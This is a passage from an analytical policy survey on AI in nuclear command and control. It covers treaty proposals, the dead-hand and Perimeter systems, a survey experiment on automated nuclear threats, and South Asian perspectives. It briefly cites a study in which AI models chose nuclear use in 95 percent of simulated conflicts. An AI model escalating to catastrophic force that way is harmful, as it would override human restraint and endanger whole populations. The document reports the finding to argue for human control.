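Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association spoke at the assembly on 14 July, two days before the signing. He was more specific than the declaration about what a treaty should forbid. He considers national policies inadequate because governments can change them, so he wants new domestic legislation and international agreements.

Kimball's first rule is that AI programs that assist early warning must have no physical connection to launch authority, so that a person has to relay any warning. The rule conflicts with the Pentagon's plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. Kimball worries that a misconfigured program meant for conventional operations could cause the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. Separation does not protect against a president believing a false alarm, which is one reason Kimball also wants states to give up postures that call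 for prompt retaliation.

He would also forbid AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets, both in war plans that the military prepares in peacetime and in "adaptive" targeting during a war. Lin disagrees with him about peacetime plans. Lin judges each function of nuclear command by six conditions that make AI less risky:

- The stakes are low.
- Companies use AI for something similar.
- A person has time to review the output.
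- Somebody can check the output against facts.
- Operators can switch off the AI without losing the rest of the system.
- There are ways to limit the worst consequences of a failure.

In Lin's rough assessment, day-to-day management of the forces meets all six conditions, planning five, monitoring of threats about four, the transmission and execution of orders two, and the decision to use nuclear weapons only one. The count gives the conditions equal weight, though they probably aren't equally important, and Lin offers it only to start a discussion. But it explains why he sees less risk in preparing a target list in advance than in choosing targets during an attack. Planners can spend months reviewing a list that AI helped draw up, while a president under attack has to trust whatever he is shown.

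Lin's distinction is sensible if planners actually review the list. If they approve it without checking, its mistakes will stay in the war plan until a crisis, when nobody has time to find them. Kimball's rule avoids that danger, but someone would have to define "selection", because the programs that already sort satellite images for American analysts have some influence over which targets the analysts pick.

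Kimball's third proposal is for nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts. The states would describe the AI tools in their command systems and what they had done to reduce the risks, and the group could consider further limits. Reporting would reveal much less than an inspection, so it is easier to accept. But a government could leave out its most worrying tool, and the group would have no obvious way to find out. Still, regular reports would force each government to give a consistent account of its policy, which rivals could compare with their own intelligence.

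### Steps that need no treaty

Nikita Gryazin, a fellow at the European Leadership Network (ELN), responded to the declaration on 27 July in the ELN's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He writes that the proposed treaty deserves serious consideration but would take a long time to negotiate, and that governments can do a lot in the meantime with tools they already have.

One of Gryazin's models is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance. Governments could begin a similar arrangement for AI by voluntarily explaining their principles for human control and giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. They could also test their hotlines regularly and agree on how to use them after an AI-related incident. At a minimum, Gryazin thinks, leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment.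 The Rome workshop did not list that condition, but leaders cannot question the software unless they know it was used.

These steps could start soon and might build habits that would help with a later treaty. But Gryazin also recommends taking weapons off high alert, which is no easier without a treaty than with one, because generals will object either way that the missiles would be easier to destroy.

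Defenders of prompt launch have a serious argument. An attacker who expects the missiles to be launched before his warheads arrive gains little by targeting their silos, so the threat of prompt launch may help deter an attack. If missiles were taken off alert, a crisis could also start a race to put them back on, in which each side took the other's preparations as a sign of war. Critics can reply that submarines already give the largest nuclear powers a way to retaliate after an attack. The strength of this reply depends on how long submarines stay hard to find.

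Political conditions also make the five recognised nuclear powers unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in their command systems. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Kimball reports that at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that spring, the five powers forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold "urgent" discussions.

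Lin, too, considers verifiable agreements on AI in nuclear command unlikely, partly because civilian companies lead the technology's development and because Russian and Western experts have very different ideas of what AI is. He thinks states might still share their concerns and promise in principle to keep people in charge. Participants in the Rome workshop were more hopeful. They thought that no single treaty would be enough to govern AI, but that states could combine binding bans on particular uses with voluntary standards and political commitments.

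Kimball would start by having the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which he puts at fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China and 96 for Britain and France together. Satellites can count most launchers without inspectors having to enter a building. He hopes a freeze would improve relations enough for talks about AI. China might see it as a demand to stay behind, although Kimball argues that these numbers would leave every country able to deter an attack.

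A president could also unilaterally stop planning to launch on warning. Rivals could not confirm this and might keep preparing for the worst, but a false alarm in the president's own warning system would be less likely to end in a launch. The president would need to persuade military commanders that enough weapons would survive an attack, and leave clear instructions about who could order retaliation if the president were killed.

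## The expert case that AI could strengthen nuclear stability

Some experts think better software could give leaders more time to decide, as taking missiles off high alert would, and that keeping AI out of nuclear forces has dangers of its own. The most widely accepted of their three main claims is that AI can make warning systems and retaliatory forces more reliable. Some also think it can help planners foresee how a war might escalate, while people keep the launch decision. A very small number argue that automated retaliation could deter a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear forces or kill its leaders before they can respond.

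### More reliable warning and retaliation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, published in War on the Rocks in January 2024, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk if militaries used it properly. Early-warning systems can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is, and they thought AI could improve these systems. They also thought it could make second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate, more resilient.

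These improvements support each other. Better sensors give a leader fewer false alarms, and a leader who knows that enough weapons will survive an attack can wait when the sensors disagree. A rival also has less to gain from striking first.

In the 2025 debate at CSIS, Sarah Mineiro argued that because nobody can change how long a missile takes to arrive, any time software saves in identifying it and plotting its path gives the president more time to decide. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3, except in a system that releases weapons automatically, though she said she was probably exaggerating a little for the debate.

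Jessica Cox and Heather Williams made a similar distinction in 2021, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025). They favoured using AI to find weaknesses in command networks and to check compliance with arms control agreements from satellite images, but wanted a person to decide on targets and nuclear use.

The argument is strongest for communications, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative also considered the safest use. It is weaker for early warning. Depp and Scharre do not measure how much AI would reduce false alarms, and a detector sensitive enough to miss fewer real missiles usually raises more false alarms. Herbert Lin pointed out in Hiroshima that the time saved is also limited, because even instant detection leaves only the missile's flight time.

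Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, said that an AI system that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time may be good enough for many jobs, but not for nuclear command. He was especially worried that operators would come to trust software that works well in peacetime but then fails in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. The format required him to argue against AI, so he may have sounded more hostile to it than he is. His article with Depp suggests a partial remedy of using two independent AI systems with different algorithms and training data. NTI's researchers later proposed a similar multi-model rule.

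Some ways of making retaliatory forces harder to destroy would create new risks. A nuclear-armed drone on patrol might survive an attack on its base, but Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle that can return home. Unlike a missile, a drone could be sent out before a leader had decided to attack, and the leader would then depend on its software and radio link to keep control of the warhead. American operators have lost control of unarmed drones. In 2017 a small Army drone lost contact in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver, and in 2011 Iran obtained a secret stealth drone.

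### Lin's five principles

Lin tried to weigh costs and benefits for each use in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He treats AI as another way to program a computer, so it could go anywhere that nuclear forces already use computers. Nobody objects to auto-complete in a report about missile maintenance, and he considers a computer that decides to launch absurd. Most serious proposals fall between the two, and he offers five principles for judging them:

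- People remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. Phrases such as "meaningful human control" help because they focus attention on what those people are supposed to do.
- The risks and benefits of AI depend on the rest of a country's nuclear posture, including its weapons, doctrine and command arrangements.
- States are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to AI that threatens each other's nuclear forces, because they could not verify them.
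- Each state can reduce the risks from its own AI through restraint. Lin's tests for this are the six conditions he later presented at Pugwash's Hiroshima conference.
- In the right context, AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons.

Lin's example of stronger human control is the vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously checks them for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. AI could sort the large amount of incoming information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help identify authorised people at site entrances, for instance by the way they walk. These are sensible uses because a reviewer usually has time to correct a mistake. The entrance system would still need a manual backup, since it might turn away an authorised officer in a crisis.

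The principle about posture weakens part of the case for AI in early warning. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would have less reason to launch on warning, and so less risk from a false alarm. It would presumably also gain less from faster warning software. Lin doesn't say whether the United States should give up its silos, but much of the benefit Mineiro describes depends on a posture that Washington could change.

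### Predicting an adversary's response

Peters wants to use AI to study how adversaries might react. In a war with China, American planners would have to judge how far they could go before China used nuclear weapons. Peters imagines a model that combines profiles of Chinese leaders with China's aims, each side's forces and how much each has at stake. It would estimate how likely each Chinese response was.

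In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance that it does nothing, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. If the president had ordered a nuclear response to a Chinese nuclear strike, a commander could also use the model to estimate which option was most likely to end the war. Peters would treat the answer as one input and leave the decision to people. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict how an adversary will respond better than people can.

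This is a reasonable standard, because human planners have no experience of nuclear war between nuclear powers either. But it is very hard to apply, because a forecast of 12 percent is accurate if the event happens in about 12 of every 100 similar cases, and history offers almost no similar cases. Researchers could test the model on conventional crises, which might show whether to trust the 68 and 20 percent estimates. They would learn much less about the 10 and 2 percent estimates, which matter most to a president.

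Even accurate estimates could mislead a commander who looked at one strike at a time. The Hainan example implies a 12 percent chance of nuclear use, which the commander might accept for an important target. If a campaign included ten such strikes and each independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one nuclear response would be about 72 percent (1 − 0.88^10).

Peters cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. He takes this result as a reason to keep people in charge. It also gives reason to doubt that a similar model would predict real leaders' restraint.

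Lin is more sceptical about using AI to judge an adversary's intentions, because nobody can readily check the answer against facts. Slovic and Lin (October 2026) warned in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. Peters's model would be safer in peacetime, when planners could change its assumptions and see which ones mattered. During a war it could end up ranking nuclear options for a commander who had no time to test those assumptions.

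### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States had less and less time to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the country. Missiles later cut that to half an hour or less, and hypersonic cruise missiles, then in development, might cut it to six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could evade radar and destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. An enemy who thought the president could not respond in time might be tempted to strike.

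Lowther and McGiffin considered three options that did not rely on AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by moving its land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to respond as Washington and might agree to arms control. Each had serious drawbacks. For example, if the country waited to absorb a first strike, many Americans would die before it retaliated.

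They therefore suggested a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. The system would detect an attack, pick one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That seems fair, although the president would have approved the options. Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They wrote that AI had failed many times and could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it had learned Go. They said their main concern was the lack of time, whatever solution the country chose. Even so, their proposal is hard to reconcile with Lin's 2025 statement that nobody had seriously proposed entrusting a launch decision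 to a computer.

The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual precedent, but it reportedly works more slowly than the system Lowther and McGiffin propose for the United States would. Leaders have to activate Perimeter before it can operate. Even after its sensors detect nuclear explosions, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders before passing launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons, before any had landed, and they don't mention any officer who would have to agree.

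Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from people who worked on the Soviet side. The system came online in 1985, according to a *Wired* article based on an interview with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel, and summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Lowther and McGiffin cite a book by David Hoffman that calls it "ultrafast and automated" once leaders had given the order, so it is not entirely clear how much the officer in the bunker would decide. Russian officials described Perimeter as combat ready in 2011 and improved in 2018, according to War on the Rocks.

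In a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another man whom *Wired* interviewed say that Perimeter was built to restrain Moscow's own leaders. A leader who feared that an American strike would kill him might launch on a doubtful warning, but he could wait if he knew that retaliation would follow his death.

This is the best argument for a dead hand, because such a system would make a war by mistake less likely. But the argument relies on later recollections of the designers' intentions, and these accounts include no example of a Soviet leader who waited because of Perimeter. It also justifies only a system that acts after nuclear explosions. A system that launched on warning could start a war over a false alarm before any leader had a chance to doubt the alarm.

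Automated retaliation also solves a narrower problem than its supporters suggest. After an attack, the software helps only if the country still has weapons but nobody left with the authority to launch them. James Winnefeld's plan for standing presidential orders would cover that case without automation. The software could also launch silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, but it would have to detect the attack in time, and Lowther and McGiffin were worried partly because cruise missiles are hard to detect.

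Depp and Scharre instead recommend strengthening the country's second-strike forces and want Washington to explicitly renounce dead-hand systems. O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin within a month, arguing in *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

### An experiment on automated threats

Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania noted that a country could also use automation for aggression. Suppose it seizes a neighbour's territory and threatens nuclear war if anyone intervenes. Other nuclear powers may not believe the threat, because carrying it out could get the aggressor destroyed.

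Political scientists compare nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that the first can't swerve. A computer programmed to launch might have the same effect, since fear of the consequences wouldn't stop it.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments. They questioned 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Cambridge University Press published the study in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

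In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so, and kept the final decision to launch for himself. In the third, he made the same threat but announced that an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Everyone saw the vague warning first. Members of the public then saw one of the explicit threats, while the MPs saw both in random order.

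Explicit threats worked better than the vague one, whether or not they were automated. In the first public survey, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent.

In the first survey, automating the threat raised the public's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points compared with a threat Putin controlled. Under the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 percent when Putin would decide. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its extra effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

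The MPs' average answers were much closer together:

| | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or more likely to cause an accident than the one Putin controlled. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference of roughly ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was only 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain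 to voters.

The theory held up only moderately well among the people closest to real decisions. If automation worked by making the threat more credible, the MPs' estimates of nuclear use should have risen. Taken literally, the automated threat made a launch almost certain once NATO attacked, but the MPs put the chance at 39 percent. They presumably suspected a hidden override, a malfunction or a trick, even though they were told in the scenario that the system was real.

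A real government would have to convince its enemies of that itself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) fear that states may be tempted to build such systems to coerce others. But a state could also claim to have a system it had never built. According to a summary of the article by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, they think uncertainty about whether the system exists might be enough to make an adversary back down. A bluff might bring some of the same benefit without the risk of an accidental launch.

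If states can bluff this way, their rivals will also have reason to doubt a real system. The worst outcome would be for NATO to mistake a working system for a bluff. A government could offer proof, but showing how its sensors trigger a launch might help an enemy disable or deceive them.

The experiment gives Lowther and McGiffin little support, because it did not test threats to retaliate for an attack on a country's own territory. Those threats are already fairly believable, so automation can add less to their credibility. The experiment also found that explicit nuclear threats had drawbacks for the country making them, because they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and increased support for military spending. Schwartz and Horowitz say that states should not adopt automated launch systems and recommend stronger second-strike forces and a binding international ban.

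### If nobody delegates the launch

The June 2026 article in AI Frontiers argues that this debate focuses on the wrong danger. It reasons that politicians would not let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, so they are very unlikely to let one start a nuclear war. It also argues that militaries have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. AI is useful for finding and hitting thousands of moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, whereas most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful, although a secret nuclear project might not appear in published requests.

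The argument is convincing for leaders who are alive and in control, but less so for a "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate after the leadership has been killed. Such a system takes no power from a leader while he lives. The Soviet Union built one, Perimeter, though it kept an officer in the bunker rather than fully automating the launch. A leader who wanted to frighten NATO might also gain from appearing to give up control, even if he hadn't.

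AI Frontiers expresses more concern about people starting a war for familiar reasons that AI makes worse, such as arms races. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but leaders seem to regard AI as a contest in which second place means defeat, so a much smaller gap in AI could alarm them. They may also misjudge the gap, because software is harder to count than bombers or missiles, and Americans in the 1950s wrongly believed the Soviet Union led in both.

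AI also helps guide hypersonic glide weapons around sensors and defences, which could leave a leader less than ten minutes to decide. Lowther and McGiffin proposed a machine that could respond in time to much the same threat. AI Frontiers proposes limiting the weapons instead. Rivals can observe a missile more easily than an algorithm, so such a limit should be easier to verify than a ban on automated launch. But Russia, China and the United States all have glide weapons or are developing them, so each would have to give something up.

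## Indian and Pakistani expert views

A ballistic missile can fly between India and Pakistan in under ten minutes, which may be too little time to check whether a warning is real. Leaders in both countries already have as little time to respond to an attack as glide weapons might leave an American president. Experts on both sides generally want people to decide on nuclear use, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Pakistani experts point to India's growing ability to find and destroy Pakistan's missiles, while Indian experts point to China, Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first, and international rules that may not suit India.

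### A short flight and a disputed border

Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher, compared South Asia with the Cold War in the third volume of the SIPRI series that Boulanin began. The superpowers were far apart, and neither suffered terrorist attacks at home that it blamed on the other. India and Pakistan share a long, partly disputed border, and an attack by an armed group can start a crisis between them. Their warning systems are also more limited than the superpowers' were. When the volume came out in April 2020, India was only beginning to follow China in developing satellites that detect missile launches. Petr Topychkanov, who edited the volume, thought immature automated sensors would carry a high risk of false alarms.

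A conventional war could also turn nuclear sooner. Both countries have weapons that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so a radar track may not show which kind is coming. India promises not to use nuclear weapons first and to retaliate massively if anyone uses them against it. Pakistan refuses to rule out using them first because it also relies on them to deter India's stronger conventional forces. According to CENJOWS, an Indian military think tank, Pakistan has built short-range nuclear weapons to deter quick, limited attacks under India's "Cold Start" plan.

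India and Pakistan traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. In Pakistan, military commanders hold the missiles, and the Strategic Plans Division, the national command authority's secretariat, holds the warheads. Keeping them apart probably protects against a false alarm better than any rule about software, because a government that must first fetch and fit its warheads can't launch within ten minutes, even if its computers show an incoming attack.

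That protection is getting weaker because submarines have to carry their missiles and warheads together, and both countries have been developing nuclear weapons for use at sea. India is also adding land-based "canisterised" missiles, which come sealed in a launch tube and could be stored with the warhead attached. These are more worrying in a false alarm than submarine missiles, since a submarine that is hard to find doesn't need to fire on a warning.

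### What the Colombo authors proposed

The essays grew out of a workshop that SIPRI and a Sri Lankan foundation held in Colombo on 25 and 26 February 2019. Eleven days earlier, an attack at Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, had set off a crisis in which India and Pakistan both used nuclear-capable aircraft before the month ended. Two of the eight authors were Indian, one was Pakistani and two were Sri Lankan. None was Chinese, a significant gap because India sees China as a long-term threat. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, not for their governments.

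Kritika Roy, of a defence research institute in New Delhi, did not expect AI in India's most critical weapon systems for many years, although a defence ministry task force had recommended in 2018 that India become a significant power in military AI, including for nuclear warfare. She thought slow, cautious procurement would hold the armed forces back, and that putting AI in such systems would probably require another revolution in the technology. She suggested that a machine's autonomy should depend on its task. Software might have to intercept an incoming missile by itself, but anything that could target people needed effective safeguards. As an example of software going wrong, she cited the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and share prices briefly collapsed.

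Saima Aman Sial, of the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, described a "fully automated" support system in Pakistan's nuclear command centre. Its stated purpose is to show leaders where their strategic weapons are. On visits to the Strategic Plans Division, she had also seen AI used to control entry to the building. She expected Pakistan's leaders to keep control of the launch decision and wanted leaders in every state to do the same. She also called for regional talks on nuclear modernisation and doctrine that would cover AI.

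Sanatan Kulshrestha, a retired Indian rear admiral, was more concerned about conventional weapons. He argued that drone swarms carrying new explosives could soon do as much damage as an early atomic bomb, without the radiation, and he wanted international safeguards for such weapons. The comparison is hard to accept, because the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Even if the new explosives matched today's at a hundredth of the weight, the most optimistic forecast Kulshrestha cites, a swarm would have to carry 150 tonnes to equal it. A much smaller swarm could still destroy missile launchers, which is what Pakistan worries about.

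Kulshrestha also suggested that India guard its borders with armed robots to reduce the risk to its soldiers. Topychkanov objected that the other side might see such robots as preparation for an attack, and that a false alarm could set them off before anyone had time to check it.

The experts disagreed most about remedies. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer in Colombo, wanted a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, including those whose operators merely approve what the machine suggests. Topychkanov thought neither India nor Pakistan would want a ban on developing them and preferred to begin with talks and more openness. Meegoda recommended that China, India and Pakistan set up nuclear risk-reduction centres like the American and Russian ones, which exchange notifications, and adopt rules for encounters between their navies. Topychkanov added that AI could help the three countries interpret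 satellite and aerial images of one another's forces if they agreed on joint monitoring. Experts from the three countries already held Track II talks but avoided discussing nuclear weapons and emerging technology.

### Whether India could find Pakistan's missiles

Pakistan protects its nuclear weapons by hiding and moving them, so it is especially vulnerable to AI-guided conventional missiles, which threaten mobile launchers. In her essay, Sial listed other Indian programmes that made this worse. India was buying Russian S-400 air defence systems for about 5 billion dollars, developing its own missile interceptors and extending the range of its cruise missiles. In March 2019 it also destroyed one of its own satellites in a test.

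Sial imagined India shooting down a Pakistani military satellite in the same way. Pakistan's leaders would then have one fewer source of information when judging whether the loss was the first step in an attack on their nuclear forces. She expected Pakistan to respond to better Indian surveillance with more mobile launchers or stronger defences, and feared that both countries would move towards higher readiness. She conceded that perceptions might drive this more than India's real capabilities, because both governments are secretive about AI.

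In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), Manpreet Sethi, of an air power institute in New Delhi, accepts that AI could help an attacker find mobile missiles and perhaps submarines. But she argues that no attacker can be certain of destroying every weapon, and that this uncertainty is enough to deter an attack.

Her argument depends partly on missile defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pakistan has 100 launchers with one missile each, and that India has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. India's chance of destroying all 100 is only about 0.6 percent (0.95^100). If India can also shoot down 80 percent of the missiles that survive, each launcher has a 1 percent chance of landing a warhead on India, and the chance that no warhead lands rises to about 37 percent (0.99^100). An Indian leader would be mad to accept those odds, but a Pakistani planner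 might still worry that they were shifting in India's favour.

The calculation also assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which might not hold if India used AI. A single model searching for every launcher might find nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them. Total success and total failure would then both be more likely than calculated, and India could not know beforehand which to expect. This uncertainty supports Sethi's argument, although Pakistan's leaders would have to trust India's leaders to see it the same way.

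India's delegation told a UN disarmament debate in October 2025 that India would not use nuclear weapons first and that any nuclear escalation would come from Pakistan. Sial had argued five years earlier that Indian doctrine was already shifting towards pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces, and Topychkanov noted that many experts doubted India would strictly keep its no-first-use promise. The promise also does not cover conventional strikes on Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which are the strikes AI would improve most.

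*South Asia's AI arms race*, a commentary in The News International, raised another Pakistani fear, that AI would embolden India to launch on warning. Launching on warning would be difficult with ten minutes' notice and warheads in storage, but canisterised missiles would make it easier.

### China and rules from outside

Indian experts object to treating Pakistan and India as a pair. Topychkanov described the resulting deadlock in 2020. Pakistan would like a nuclear arms control agreement with India, while India cares more about limiting China's arsenal, and China has shown no interest in exchanging nuclear data with India.

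Pakistan's government has nevertheless continued to propose a Strategic Restraint Regime, as it has since the 1990s. The regime would cover nuclear restraint, a halt to the missile race and measures to reduce risk. Dawn's *Gen Mirza seeks reciprocal steps from India for nuclear risk reduction* reports that General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior joint commander, called for reciprocal steps again. According to the article, India has consistently dismissed these proposals on the grounds that China is its primary threat. This is a fair reason to reject a limit that binds only India and Pakistan, but it doesn't address Pakistan's worry, since India can also use surveillance software bought to watch Chinese launchers to watch Pakistani ones.

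The Indian think tank CENJOWS warns that Pakistan's deployment of short-range nuclear weapons raises serious concerns about command and control, since commanders near the front might have to use them quickly or lose them. The Pakistani reply, as Sial put it, is that the Strategic Plans Division holds all warheads centrally. Central storage is reassuring in peacetime but less so in war, when the weapons must be moved forward to be useful.

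India is also wary of rules that other states write. In December 2025, India, Pakistan and China abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI in nuclear command, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. Nichole Ballawar, who used to work with India's foreign ministry, gives a personal interpretation of the Indian vote in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026). Ballawar thinks India feared unequal obligations for nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the resolution's central demand, which the United Nations quotes in its record of the vote, is that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and it does not distinguish between states inside and outside the treaty. If Ballawar is right, the Indian government was probably worried less about this demand than about where such rules might lead.

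India has also been selective about other rules for military AI. In November 2025 it voted for a broader resolution on the subject but abstained on two paragraphs. In explaining its vote, India rejected any obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

### What the two governments have said

In 1988, a decade before open nuclear competition between India and Pakistan began, an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command systems "stand in danger of becoming increasingly automated". In October 2025, SIPRI researchers found that India had no clear official position on its own forces. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, stated one in February 2026, when he told the same conference that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans".

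Misri's statement, as Ballawar quotes it, covers only the decision itself, like China's promise, so it is narrower than the wording Pakistan has endorsed. According to News On AIR's *Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri stresses India’s commitment to responsible use* (2026), Misri also mentioned India's national framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. That framework might require people to check the information behind a decision, but it applies to defence in general and is not a promise about nuclear forces.

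Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, went further at the UN Security Council in September 2025. According to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, he said that applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited" and called AI-driven command systems a grave danger. Pakistan is also among the more vocal supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. This position suits a country that expects its rival to have better technology, though it may still be sincere. Neither government has published enough to show what AI its nuclear forces use. SIPRI (2026) had to rely partly on media and industry reports for its survey of China, India and the United States because official policy was so unclear.

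### Lessons from May 2025

Asif also cited the four-day conflict of May 2025 as evidence. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*, he told the Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions and dual-capable cruise missiles against another for the first time. He represented one of the combatants, and his statement doesn't establish how much autonomy the munitions had.

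In APLN's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Sahar Khan (2026), formerly of the Stimson Center in Washington, draws a more cautious lesson from the conflict. She sees it as further proof of how fast an India–Pakistan crisis can grow. She thinks AI's most immediate effect is speed. Commanders might have only seconds to verify a threat, and a mistaken response could escalate the conflict before political leaders can intervene. Drones add to the danger because it can be hard to tell who launched them. She also thinks AI can affect nuclear decisions without entering nuclear command, by making leaders believe that the enemy can find their forces.

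Both armed forces have continued to buy and practise with such systems. Pakistan's air force combined crewed aircraft with strike drones and AI-enabled operations in its Golden Eagle exercise in February 2026. South Asian Voices' *Next-Gen Air Warfare in South Asia* (2026) describes a fear that faster systems will prioritize preset goals over judgment and restraint.

Indian and Pakistani experts have had few chances to debate these lessons with each other. The military AI session at a CISS conference in Islamabad had speakers from Russia, a Geneva institute, an American research centre and Pakistan, but none from India (CISS 2025). The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) has done more to bring the two sides together. It published Sethi's and Khan's papers, and retired generals Amit Sharma of India and Jehangir Karamat of Pakistan signed its *Group Statement* on fail-safe measures. But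 that statement addresses nuclear forces worldwide, not the particular problems of South Asia.

### Proposals for the region

Khan thinks India and Pakistan can reduce the risk without a large arms control treaty. She wants both countries to declare publicly that people will control nuclear launches. She also wants a hotline for drone incidents and "pause-and-verify" rules for automated air defences.

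Suppose forty drones cross the border and an air defence system identifies a truck on the other side as their launcher. Under Khan's rule, the system could still shoot down the drones at once, but someone would have to confirm the identification from a second source before adding the truck to the list of targets. This pause is sensible because it doesn't delay the defence against the drones. The truck might drive away in the meantime, so commanders would sometimes lose a real target, but it might also belong to a nuclear missile unit.

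Sethi proposes seven measures that every nuclear-armed state could adopt on its own. She would physically disconnect launch command from early warning and decision support, and keep nuclear warheads off autonomous weapons. She wants people to be able to slow the process at every stage and to have secure channels for talking to the adversary. She would prohibit both cyberattacks on nuclear command and AI tools for corrupting its data. Most unusually, she suggests that states might forbid AI from drawing up response options for leaders. India can accept that restriction more easily than most if it keeps its no-first-use pledge.

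The governments' known positions on the main regional ideas are as follows:

| Proposal | Made by | India's government | Pakistan's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledges of human control over launches | Khan | Has said humans would take the decision | Has endorsed broader wording |
| Binding limits on autonomous weapons | Kumaraguru, among others | Resists a categorical ban | In favour |
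| Strategic Restraint Regime | Pakistan's government | Rejects it, citing China | In favour |
| Risk-reduction centres that include China | Meegoda | No known reply | No known reply |
| Drone hotline and pause-and-verify rules | Khan | No known reply | No known reply |

A joint pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control looks closest to adoption, because India and Pakistan have each already said most of what it would contain. The two governments would still have to agree on wording, and they haven't announced any talks on it.

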